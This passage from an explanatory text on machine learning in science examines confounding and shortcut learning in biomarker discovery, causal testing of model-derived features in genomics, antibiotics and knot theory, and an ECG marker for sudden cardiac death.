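The test doesn't establish Goodfire's conclusion that fragment length generalises better than methylation. The two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, though overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. The difference between the estimates is 0.23. Judging by the widths of the intervals, its standard error would be about 0.16 if the errors of the two estimates were independent. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from about −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. Testing both classifiers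 on the same people can make the comparison more precise, but the errors would need a correlation of about 0.5 for the difference to be significant.

The result for all three kinds of information is also likely to be somewhat too high, because Goodfire tried two more combinations on the same 25 people and 0.84 was the best score among the six classifiers. If a length classifier had a true AUROC of 0.78, it would take about 165 patients and 165 healthy people to narrow the interval to about 0.73 to 0.83.

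On data from a study of Parkinson's disease, Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. The evidence for a difference is stronger here. The score is 0.27 below even the lower Alzheimer's score of 0.78, and a rough calculation treating the two groups as independent, since they contain different people, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The classifier therefore doesn't seem to respond to every disease of the nervous system. It may still respond to cancer, which also changes fragment lengths. *Knowledge-informed multimodal cfDNA analysis improves sensitivity and generalization in cancer detection* (2025) reports more fragments of around 145 DNA letters in cancer patients and more of the longer fragments in healthy people.

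Goodfire itself warns that fragment length may predict the disease "because it tracks real pathology, or because it correlates with confounders". The study did not include the experiments needed to find out which is true.

### Sample handling and fragment length

The obvious confounder is how the blood is handled after it is drawn. In *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018) extracted DNA from the same pool of plasma, the liquid part of the blood, with seven commercial kits. The share of the DNA that consisted of short fragments differed widely between kits.

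Delayed processing made much less difference when the blood was stored with a preservative. The team took three tubes of blood from each of 23 healthy volunteers. They processed one within an hour and kept the other two, which contained a preservative, for 24 and 72 hours before processing. The average shares of short DNA were 87%, 88% and 90% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

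Samples from everyday research varied more. Among 219 clinical samples, the median share was 82.5% in archived plasma and 91.1% in plasma that staff had processed promptly for DNA analysis. The share was probably lower in archived plasma because blood cells burst while a tube stands and release long pieces of DNA, much as they leak potassium. The review *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics* cites evidence of such contamination when blood stands for more than six hours in an ordinary collection tube.

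Laboratory differences can also remain after data processing. *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction from cell-free DNA* (2025) ran data on healthy people from several studies through the same software, and the samples still clustered by study, by extraction kit and by the kit used to prepare the DNA for sequencing. The literature offers no simple correction. *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* (2025) lists 27 studies of sample handling and describes their conclusions as somewhat contradictory, partly because few used the same methods.

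None of this shows that handling produced the Alzheimer's result. For that, handling would have to differ between patients and healthy people, for example because patients gave blood at a busy clinic and the others at a research centre, and a similar difference would have to exist in OPTIMA. Some sequencing methods leave out very long DNA, which would reduce the effect of burst cells. Goodfire also replaced each person's measurements with their ranks across the 354 regions, so a change that lengthened fragments equally everywhere would cancel out. But DNA from burst blood cells might affect some regions more than others, which would change the ranks. The matching for age and sex doesn't address this possibility.

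Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* says that experimental validation is in progress and announces a publication. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. Good results there would not by themselves confirm the 11 length measures, because Pleiades also has access to methylation.

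### Checks for confounding

Matching gives the sick and healthy groups the same distribution of a suspected confounder. In the two-hospital example, the analyst would pair each sick person with a healthy one from the same hospital, which gives 360 of each at A and 40 of each at B. The bright corner then appears in 90% of both groups, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. This discards 1,200 of the 2,000 images. Matching works only for factors that somebody has recorded, and a network may switch to another shortcut when one is removed, as happened with the knee X-rays. It also can't fix data in which all the sick people came from one site and all the healthy people from another. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise every participating hospital to collect data from both groups.

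With data from several sites, researchers can select the features and train the model on all but one site, test it on the remaining site, and repeat until each site has served as the test. For the knee X-rays, that would mean five rounds. A shortcut that exists at only one site can't help at the others. Researchers should also check that the same features come up in every round. This method won't detect a shortcut common to all the sites, such as the chest drain.

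Another check is to test whether the candidate marker predicts the site. This is best done among healthy people only, since differences in disease rates could otherwise make even a real marker predict the site. For the fragment lengths, one could test whether the 11 measures predict the extraction kit or the hours before processing in people without Alzheimer's disease. If they do, confounding is possible but not proven, because a model may not use a difference it could detect, and healthy people may truly differ between regions. A confounder within each site remains possible even if they don't. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a method that trains a model on more than one task at once to test directly whether it uses an attribute as a shortcut. In some cases, the method showed that shortcuts were not the reason a model performed unequally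 across groups of patients.

Researchers can also test the marker on a negative control, an outcome that it should not predict, such as beer drinking for the knee X-rays. A good negative control shares the suspected confounder with the real outcome. Suppose that broken wrists are also much more common among the patients of hospital A. If the bright corner predicts broken wrists, it is a flawed marker of the disease. If broken wrists are equally common at both hospitals, the corner gets an AUROC of 0.5 and the test misses the flaw. The Parkinson's result has the same weakness, because it counts against a handling problem only if staff in that study treated the samples of patients and healthy people as differently as staff in the Alzheimer's study may have done. A marker that predicts the negative control is not necessarily spurious, either. Fragment lengths also predict cancer, but probably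 because of biology rather than a fault in the data.

An external cohort is most informative when its collection procedure differs from the original one. If a second clinic also let its patients' tubes stand overnight and compared them with fresh blood from donors, its data would appear to confirm potassium as a marker, with an AUROC of about 0.90. The strongest design takes blood from everyone in the same way before anybody knows who has the disease, so that the diagnosis can't affect the handling. Age and other illnesses can still confound the result. *The impact of preanalytical variables on the analysis of cell-free DNA* (2024) lists diet, exercise, infection and diabetes among the things that may affect cell-free DNA.

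A failure in an external cohort doesn't prove that a marker is spurious. The new patients may have milder disease, the laboratory may measure the marker differently, or the group may be too small. A convincing test of the fragment lengths would fix the 11 measures and their weights in advance, record how long each tube stood, and include several hundred people with suspected dementia from many clinics. SANDBOX enrols patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease, so its samples could be used for such a test if the staff recorded how they handled them.

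## Experiments that change the feature itself

Suppose a large study confirmed the link between DNA fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease at every clinic. Doctors could then use the lengths as a marker, but nobody would know whether changing the fragments would change the disease. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and measure the outcome.

Researchers can change a feature in the model's input to learn what the model's output depends on, or change it in the world to learn what the outcome depends on. Shuffling a column, covering part of a photograph and replacing genes in a classifier's input are all changes of the first kind, and they don't change the patients.

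### A marker that predicts a disease without causing it

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Here is a simple one:

marker ← inflammation → disease

Suppose half of all people have the inflammation, but nobody measures it. The inflammation raises the chance of a high marker from 20% to 80%, and the chance of the disease from 5% to 30%. The marker itself has no effect on the disease. Of the people with a high marker, 80% have the inflammation, so 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% of them get the disease. Of the people with a low marker, 10% do.

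A model given only the marker will learn these two rates. If an analyst changes a patient's marker from high to low in the input, the predicted risk falls from 25% to 10%. If a doctor gives everyone with a high marker a drug that lowers it and does nothing else, 25% of them still get the disease. The model now predicts a 10% risk for these patients, so after the drug the marker is no longer a reliable predictor.

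The marker is good enough for diagnosis. A doctor who sends people with a high value for further tests will find the disease in them two and a half times as often as in other people. But the marker would make a poor drug target. A trial could fail to reveal this if the drug also reduced the inflammation, because the marker and the disease would then both decline. An experiment on a marker therefore has to change the marker and as little else as possible.

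Modhukur and colleagues set different requirements for a feature in cancer depending on its use. A drug target needs an experiment that changes it, but a diagnostic marker doesn't. For a drug target, researchers also have to show that the effect is specific and not just general poisoning of the cells. For a marker meant to predict who will benefit from a treatment, they have to show that the benefit differs between patients with and without the marker.

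A protein can also guide a drug to a tumour even if the tumour doesn't depend on that protein. The protein mainly has to be much more common on the tumour than on healthy tissue. Modhukur and colleagues give the example of DLL3 in glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Experiments confirmed that DLL3 is accessible on the cell surface and that a small designed molecule binds to it.

### Editing the DNA of stem cells

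DNA is well suited to comparing the two kinds of change, because researchers can make the same edit in a model's input and in a living cell. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) did both in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. They studied Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four DNA-binding proteins that help control genes in mouse embryonic stem cells. Each binds preferentially to certain motifs, but biologists knew little about how the arrangement of motifs affects binding.

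The team measured where the proteins bind and found 147,974 regions. They trained a network called BPNet to predict binding at every position in a 1,000-letter stretch of DNA from its sequence. On chromosomes withheld from training, it predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. The team then used DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the network to score each letter's contribution. They grouped the high-scoring stretches into 51 motifs and chose 11 for further study.

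To find rules of cooperation, they experimented on the model. They put one motif into random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding, h_A. Then they added a second motif at a chosen distance and recorded the new height at the first motif, h_AB:

effect of the second motif = h_AB ÷ h_A

A ratio above 1 means the second motif helps. A Sox2 motif helped Nanog bind, most strongly within 35 letters, but a Nanog motif didn't help Sox2 bind. Nanog's binding also rose and fell as the distance between motifs increased, repeating about every 10.5 letters, which is one turn of the DNA helix.

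All of this described the network. To test it in cells, the team chose a region with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters in one motif or the other. They grew three independent cell lines for each edit and measured the binding again:

| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost gone near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
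| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

The one-way cooperation appeared as predicted. Because the edits changed only two letters, other differences between regions of the genome can't easily explain the result. But the team tested only one region, chosen because it showed the pattern. Using three cell lines guards against a laboratory accident but doesn't rule out that the region is unusual. The edits also disabled motifs without moving them, so they didn't directly test whether a distance of 10.5 letters works better than one of 15. The evidence for that rule comes from the spacing of motifs in the genome and from binding measured at different spacings.

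Researchers have since applied the same method to other groups of proteins. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* applies BPNet to five proteins in mouse trophoblast stem cells, which can form part of the placenta. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* covers the original four proteins and a fifth, Zic3, which BPNet had identified as a partner of Nanog. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, researchers inserted 138 pairs of motifs into the inputs of models for 189 human cell types. Nobody could edit that many combinations in living cells, but the insertions show only what the models have learned.

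A model can also learn the biases of a laboratory method. *ChromBPNet* describes models of DNA accessibility, which biologists can measure with an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and an uncorrected model's scores highlighted those sequences. Editing such a false motif in a living cell could even seem to confirm it, because the edit would change where the enzyme cuts without changing how accessible the DNA is. Measuring accessibility with a different method would expose the error. Avsec and colleagues reduced the risk by giving BPNet a control measurement during training, so that it would not learn known biases of their method.

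### A class of antibiotics

In chemistry, the features are parts of molecules. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to predict the antibiotic activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 compounds.

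To explain a promising prediction, a search algorithm cut parts off the molecule in the model's input and looked for a small piece for which the model still predicted high activity. Molecules that shared such a piece formed a possible new class of antibiotics. The team then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in these classes. One class worked against the drug-resistant bacteria MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh.

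Wong said in the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* that the molecules attack bacterial membranes without substantially damaging human ones. The molecules break down the difference in electric charge and acidity across the membrane, which bacteria need to store energy.

The mouse experiments show that the compounds fight infection, but not that the highlighted piece is responsible, since the rest of the molecule could matter as much. Chemists can test this by comparing molecules that are nearly identical except for that piece. They need the answer to design the next molecule, even though a doctor can use a working drug without it.

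The laboratory has since moved from finding molecules to designing them. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan and colleagues made 24 designed compounds. Seven selectively killed or stopped bacteria, and two worked in mice. These results are early, and Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) estimate in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that around 90% of candidate molecules fail before or during the first phase of human trials.

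### A conjecture about knots

In mathematics, a proof can replace the experiment, and it covers every case, including those that no dataset contains. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between two kinds of knot invariant, which are quantities that stay the same when a knot is bent without being cut. One was the signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. The other kind describes the geometry of the space around the knot, such as the volume of that space.

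The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. On held-out knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. To learn which invariants mattered, they computed

score of feature i = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's error on one knot. Three numbers stood out, all of which describe the surface of a tube around the knot. If one cuts this surface open and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot and is an ordinary number. The other, μ, runs around the knot and is a complex number, which counts as two features. A new network that received only these three numbers did as well as the first.

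The mathematicians combined them into a quantity that they called the natural slope:

slope = real part of λ/μ

It measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles. A linear model with the slope as its only input also reached 78%, so the slope contained everything that the network had found. The slope was close to twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, for example, the signature is −8 and the slope is −18.6. The team conjectured that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every knot of this geometric kind satisfies

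|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

The conjecture was false, although several large datasets supported it, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots with 80 crossings. The team found counterexamples among 35,870 knots that they had built for the purpose from repeated braids.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains how counterexamples to the conjecture arise. When three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are repeatedly twisted together, each full twist in the long run changes the slope by 9 but twice the signature by only 8. The gap between them therefore grows without limit, while the volume stays below a fixed value. Random knots seldom contain such long twists, so testing more of them would have made the false conjecture seem even better supported.

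The repair came from another invariant with a high score, the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. Heavy twisting makes it small. The mathematicians proved that, for some constant c,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

In their data, a constant of 0.234 was just large enough, and they suspect that 0.3 is enough for all knots. They also proved a version that leaves out the injectivity radius and instead corrects the slope for short loops in the space around the knot.

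### The second conjecture and later work on it

The 2021 study also addressed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, then about 40 years old. Each suitable pair of permutations, or reorderings of a list, has a graph and a polynomial. According to the conjecture, one can compute the polynomial from the graph alone.

A network predicted the polynomials well, and gradient scores showed which parts of the graphs it relied on. In ten retrainings, these parts contained unusually many edges of one type, although the network's input didn't include edge types. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into a hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, and a smaller graph of the original kind. They proved that one such split always gives the right polynomial, and conjectured that all of them do. They checked the conjecture on about 3 million graphs from permutations of up to seven items,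 and on more than 130,000 larger ones.

Mathematicians have since made partial progress. *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) deals with one coefficient of the polynomial. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) proves a related statement for one class of splits and calls the approach very promising. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) report that OpenAI released an internal model's proposed proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture in October 2026. They also report that a stronger conjecture remains open. The 2021 conjecture about every split is also stronger than combinatorial invariance, so a proof of combinatorial invariance would not settle it by itself.

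### When nobody can change the feature

Researchers can't edit a patient's genes to test a marker, and many other experiments would be unethical or take decades. In these cases, they look for something that has already changed the feature for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident changes the feature. A model trained on health records might find that people who received the shingles vaccine develop dementia less often, but these people may also take better care of their health. In Wales, only people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get the vaccine. Eyting, Xie and colleagues used this rule in *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (2025). Among people born a week too early, 0.01% received the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later. They estimated that vaccination lowered the chance of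 a dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 7.1.

The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off, which is plausible for a date of birth in early September unless another programme used the same date. The result applies to people near the cut-off who got the vaccine because they were eligible, and the effect could differ in younger people.

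Genetic variants can serve the same purpose, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies a child inherits. Epidemiologists call this approach Mendelian randomisation, and the variant an instrument:

variant → marker → disease

effect of the marker on the disease = effect of the variant on the disease ÷ effect of the variant on the marker

The calculation assumes linear effects and depends on three other assumptions. The variant must change the marker. It must not share a cause with the disease, as it would if both were more common in people of one ancestry. And it must affect the disease only through the marker. Researchers can check the first of these three in data, but they can never fully check the other two.

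People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so HDL helps to predict them. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (2012), Voight, Peloso and colleagues studied a genetic variant that raises HDL by 0.14 millimoles per litre. If HDL itself were protective, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Their odds were only 1% lower, with a 95% interval from 12% lower to 11% higher. Genetic differences in LDL cholesterol did change the risk. A model that predicts heart attacks could rely on both, and nobody could tell from its scores which one to change with a drug.

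Variants in the genes for DNA-cutting enzymes might be usable instruments for the fragment lengths in Alzheimer's disease. The third assumption would be the weak point, since such enzymes could affect health in other ways.

If there is no natural experiment and no instrument, a sensitivity analysis can at least show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. Suppose that the confounder is a times as common among people with a high marker as among the others, and that it multiplies the risk of the disease by b. The largest risk ratio that it can produce alone is

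a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, set a equal to b and solve for the value that would explain an observed risk ratio RR. They call the result the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the inflammation example, the risk ratio is 25% ÷ 10% = 2.5, which gives an E-value of 4.4. A confounder could explain the whole association if both its links were 4.4, or if one were weaker and the other sufficiently stronger. Inflammation is 80% ÷ 20% = 4 times as common among people with a high marker, and it multiplies the risk by 6. The formula gives 24 ÷ 9 = 2.7, which is more than the 2.5 needed to explain the association.

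The analysis assumes that confounding is the only source of bias, so errors in measurement or in the choice of patients have to be addressed separately. It also doesn't show whether a confounder of that strength exists, so someone who knows the disease has to judge that.

### Choosing which experiments to run first

Most importance scores can't support a causal claim, because they are computed from a model that has learned only associations. The usual reply is that scores are still useful if they help researchers choose experiments. Modhukur and colleagues take this position when they write that explainable AI "prioritises candidates". A laboratory that can test only 50 of 20,000 genes needs a way to choose them, and even a modest improvement in the hit rate would save money.

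However, a ranking by importance can place an effect of a disease above a cause. Suppose a gene variant carried by half of all people doubles the risk of a disease from 5% to 10%, and the disease then raises the level of a protein in 90% of patients. The protein is also high in 10% of healthy people. The variant has an AUROC of 0.59 and the protein has one of 0.90, so a model will rank the protein far above the variant, although lowering the protein would not prevent the disease. Researchers looking for drug targets can reduce this problem by training on measurements taken before the disease began.

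The genomic study offers some evidence that scores can beat simpler methods. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded where the DNA became less accessible. Avsec and colleagues found that motifs with high BPNet scores matched these places better than motifs chosen by MEME and HOMER, two standard programs that look for overrepresented sequences. Counting the most common distances between motifs would also have misled the team, because 83% of the top 1% of distances came from the remains of ancient viruses, which had copied themselves through the genome with their motifs at fixed distances.

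The knot example is weaker evidence that importance scores are useful. Davis (2021) argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that conventional statistics would probably have found the link, because there were only about a dozen features and millions of knots. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes a different type of network that identifies the same three numbers without a separate importance score.

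Davis is probably right about methods that can combine features, but testing one feature at a time would have missed λ, which the slope depends on. A knot and its mirror image have opposite signatures but the same λ, so in a collection that contains every knot together with its mirror image, λ has exactly zero correlation with the signature. Davis accepts that the network did more in the second problem, where the graphs were enormous and the importance of one type of edge surprised the mathematicians.

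The antibiotic study compared compounds with and without a highlighted piece, which comes closer to testing the ranking. But a chemist could have grouped the active compounds by shared structure without a network, so a fair test would compare the network with that method.

In a direct test, one laboratory would receive two lists of candidates, one ranked by importance scores and the other by a simple measure such as each feature's correlation with the outcome. The staff would run the same experiment on every candidate without knowing which list it came from. If 10% of the candidates on one list and 20% on the other affected the outcome, the test would need about 200 experiments per list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Candidates on both lists don't help to compare the methods, so overlapping lists would have to be longer.

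## A new electrocardiogram sign of sudden cardiac death, from model to marker

Sudden cardiac death is an unexpected death from a heart problem, usually within an hour of the first symptoms. It kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States. Many die of an arrhythmia, a faulty heart rhythm. An implanted defibrillator can stop a dangerous arrhythmia with an electric shock, but doctors have to know in advance who needs one.

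Doctors' main guide is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat, which they measure with ultrasound. The Code & Cure podcast episode *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG* gives 55% to 70% as the usual range. A much lower value can justify a defibrillator. But many people who die suddenly had a normal ejection fraction or never had the ultrasound, and most defibrillators implanted because of a low value never fire, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*.

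A team led by Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a better marker in the electrocardiogram and published the result in *Nature* in June 2026. The journal also released the reviewers' objections and Obermeyer's replies in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*.

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity for about ten seconds through electrodes on the skin. The standard version has 12 leads, each showing the activity from a different direction. Lead aVL shows it from the left shoulder. Every heartbeat produces a spike, the QRS complex, as the signal spreads through the ventricles, the chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The upward part of the spike is the R wave, and a dip below the baseline that follows it is the S wave.

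### Training on death certificates

The team had 441,614 electrocardiograms from a Swedish region, linked to death certificates and health records. They randomly assigned 30% of the patients to training the network and 30% to validating it, and sealed the data from the remaining 40%.

Sudden cardiac death occurred within a year of only 0.52% of the recordings in the validation set, so the team trained an ordinary 64-layer network, of the type used for images, on several related tasks at once. The network predicted sudden cardiac death among all patients, the cause of death among those who died within a year, and a low ejection fraction among those who had had the ultrasound. Predicting the cause of death probably helped it to separate sudden cardiac death from general poor health, which makes every kind of death more likely.

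The team used earlier randomised trials of defibrillators to decide which predictions to call high-risk. In the typical trial, 4.9% of the patients without a defibrillator died suddenly each year. The team set the cutoff so that the high-risk group would have a comparable or higher rate.

### Results on the sealed data

All the results that the reviewers saw came from the validation set. The team's plan was to retrain the network on the 60% of patients whose data they had already used, freeze it, and only then open the sealed 40%. The published results come from those sealed data, with 119,541 recordings from 35,885 people under 80, as Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports. The table compares the AUROCs before and after retraining:

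| Outcome and place | Submitted version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Dangerous arrhythmias, United States | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| Arrhythmic cardiac arrest, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The sex differences in the retina all shrank when researchers measured them in new photographs, but here the Swedish result improved. This is most likely because the final network was trained on about twice as many patients. The improvement also makes it unlikely that the team had overfitted the network to the validation set.

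In the sealed data, the network classified 2.2% of recordings as high-risk, and 7.0% of the patients in that group died suddenly within a year. The 1.9% of the sample with a low ejection fraction had a death rate of 4.6%.

News reports emphasised that ejection fraction had not flagged 86.1% of the network's high-risk group. Much of this is because many patients never had the ultrasound that measures it. In the validation set, 78% of recordings had no known ejection fraction. The more impressive result is that the network found a group with a 6.4% death rate among people whose ejection fraction was measured and normal.

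The network also misses most sudden deaths. In the submitted version, its high-risk group included 20.4% of the recordings that preceded a sudden death, compared with 18.1% for a low ejection fraction. If sudden death was as common in the sealed data as in the validation set, the final network's high-risk group included about 30% of such recordings.

The two measures work better together. In the submitted version, people with both a high-risk electrocardiogram and a low ejection fraction had by far the worst survival. Obermeyer replied that people with a low ejection fraction but no high-risk electrocardiogram did quite well. However, the figures in the same reply imply that about 3.1% of them died suddenly within a year, six times the average. A reassuring result from the network would therefore be a weak reason to withhold a defibrillator.

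### Different outcomes in the United States and Taiwan

The external cohorts recorded different outcomes from the Swedish one. In the US health system, the outcome was ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, two arrhythmias that can cause sudden death. The Taiwanese data came from emergency patients and included people who later had an arrhythmic cardiac arrest, along with controls. One reviewer considered the groups too different from the Swedish patients and suggested moving these results to the supplement or dropping them.

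The team kept them, arguing that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect. Death certificates can give the wrong cause, and touchCARDIO, a news site for heart specialists, says sudden cardiac death is badly under-recognised in routine health data. Some cardiologists put more trust in detailed case reviews like the Taiwanese ones, while others care mainly about the arrhythmias that a defibrillator can treat.

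The results are worth keeping because an error in Swedish death certificates can't explain why the network also predicts arrhythmias in American records. But because the outcomes differ, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.872 in Sweden and 0.767 in Taiwan is due to the network working less well in Taiwan. The Taiwanese result is also imprecise. In the submitted version, the Taiwanese data included only about 67 recordings from people who later had an arrest, and the 95% interval ran from 0.72 to 0.88.

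The submitted network predicted dangerous arrhythmias better in the United States (AUROC 0.792) than at home in Sweden (0.743). The team offers two explanations. Risk varies more among the American patients, which makes them easier to rank, and American hospitals earn more when they document these arrhythmias, so they probably miss fewer. The predicted risks did vary more in the American data, but the Swedish records had too little information on heart monitoring to test the second explanation.

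Unequal monitoring could also make the network look more accurate than it is. If American doctors monitor patients with visibly damaged hearts more closely, they will find more arrhythmias in those patients, and the network could score well partly by predicting who gets monitored.

Another reviewer asked how a new hospital should choose the cutoff for high risk. The team had first used the riskiest 1.8% in each country, which requires knowing the distribution of risk there. When they applied the Swedish cutoff of 4.0% predicted risk to the American data, 22.6% of recordings counted as high-risk. Of these, 10.9% preceded a dangerous arrhythmia within a year. That is a high rate, but no hospital could offer defibrillators to nearly a quarter of its patients. In the published version, the riskiest 2.2% of American recordings had a rate of 29.1%, compared with 3.8% overall.

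### Deaths that a defibrillator can't prevent

A network could predict sudden death simply by recognising frail people, who are more likely to die of any cause. As a negative control, the team tested whether the network also predicted non-arrhythmic deaths. In the submitted version, the AUROC for these deaths was 0.585 (interval 0.545 to 0.662), significantly lower than for arrhythmic arrests.

General frailty therefore can't explain most of the network's performance. But the interval lies above 0.5, so the network detects something that also predicts other deaths. This is unsurprising because a damaged heart can cause death in several ways.

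One reviewer pointed out that sudden deaths rose steeply at the top of the Swedish risk scale but recorded arrhythmias did not rise as much, so some of these deaths might have had causes that a defibrillator can't treat. The team replied that people who die suddenly often die before anyone records their heart rhythm. In their simulation, about 10% less testing in the riskiest tenth of patients was enough to produce the same pattern. This shows only that missing recordings could explain the pattern, and the team added both explanations to the article.

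### Reshaping a heartbeat

To find out what distinguishes a high-risk heartbeat, the team, which included Mullainathan, generated images to compare, as he and Ludwig had done with faces. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses heartbeats into short lists of numbers and rebuilds realistic heartbeats from such lists. Starting from a low-risk patient's heartbeat, they raised the predicted risk over thousands of small steps, which produced a sequence showing the heartbeat gradually change into one with a high predicted risk.

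Code & Cure explains that some of the changes were familiar to cardiologists. The electrical activity shifted to the left, and the R wave grew less than it should from one chest lead to the next, which can be a sign of poor blood supply to the heart.

Another change, in lead aVL, was new. The R wave there normally falls steeply, dips below the baseline and returns. In the high-risk version, the end of the wave was slurred, meaning that the line fell more slowly and never went below the baseline.

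A reviewer asked whether the result depended on the starting heartbeat, since a generator might change another heartbeat differently. The team replied that they had repeated the procedure several times and that the changes in aVL were consistently the easiest to see. Because this was a judgement by eye, they also quantified the slur with two measures. The first difference measures how steeply the line moves from point to point, and the second difference measures how abruptly its slope changes. Both are low when the wave is slurred.

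The morphs alone don't prove that the network relies on the slur, which could be just a by-product of the electrical activity shifting to the left. A direct test would be to change only the end of the wave and check whether the predicted risk rises.

### How much one lead can explain

The same reviewer found it surprising that a single lead could matter so much. In response, the team trained 12 more networks, each on one lead, and calculated the two slur measures in every lead. These are the results for aVL and the full network in the submitted version:

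| Information used | AUROC | Sudden deaths within a year among the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Network with all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Network with aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |

The predictive information is spread across the leads rather than specific to aVL, where people can see the slur most easily. The single-lead networks had AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.82, and several did better than the one for aVL. The slur measures also worked about as well in most other leads. In lead III, their AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.63. Obermeyer concedes in his reply that "it almost doesn't matter which lead we use" and says that this challenged the team's earlier belief.

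Either slur measure recovers only about 24% (0.08 ÷ 0.34) of the full network's signal. People in the most slurred 1.8% die suddenly about three times as often as average, while people in the network's high-risk group die suddenly about twelve times as often. The team says it highlights the slur as a source of hypotheses about the heart, not for its predictive power.

Headlines about a newly discovered signal tend to blur this distinction. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, reports the slur alongside a 7% death rate, but that rate is the result of the whole network. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, follows an official US definition of a biomarker as a defined, measurable characteristic, and adds that a model's risk score is not automatically a biomarker. By that definition, the slur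 is a clearer candidate than the network's risk score, although it is a much weaker predictor.

### Is the slur new?

Left axis deviation, a known leftward shift in the heart's electrical activity, often occurs with a missing S wave in aVL. A reviewer therefore asked how much the slur adds beyond left axis deviation. The team fitted regressions that included both, along with heart rate, QRS duration and other standard measurements.

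A decrease of one standard deviation in the first difference, which means more slurring, was associated with a 0.10 percentage point increase in the risk of sudden death. The same change in the axis was associated with an increase of 0.08 points. Both effects are modest, since the average risk was 0.52%, but the slur seems to add about as much as the known sign. The second difference was associated with an increase of 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant. Both slur measures were significantly associated with recorded arrhythmias.

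The validation set had 89,414 recordings from 29,108 people, so it included repeated patients, as the retinal study did. Repeated patients can make the reported standard error too small, but the result for the first difference would stay significant even if the true standard error were twice as large.

The team also compared the slur with other known signs. Doctors have linked a delayed peak of the QRS complex to heart problems, but the peak was not delayed in the high-risk heartbeats. Notches in the complex can be a sign of an earlier heart attack, but they should make the slope change more abruptly, not less.

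All these figures for the slur come from the validation set, which the team had used throughout development, so they may be somewhat too high. According to Dockrill, the published article still describes the slur as an independent predictor.

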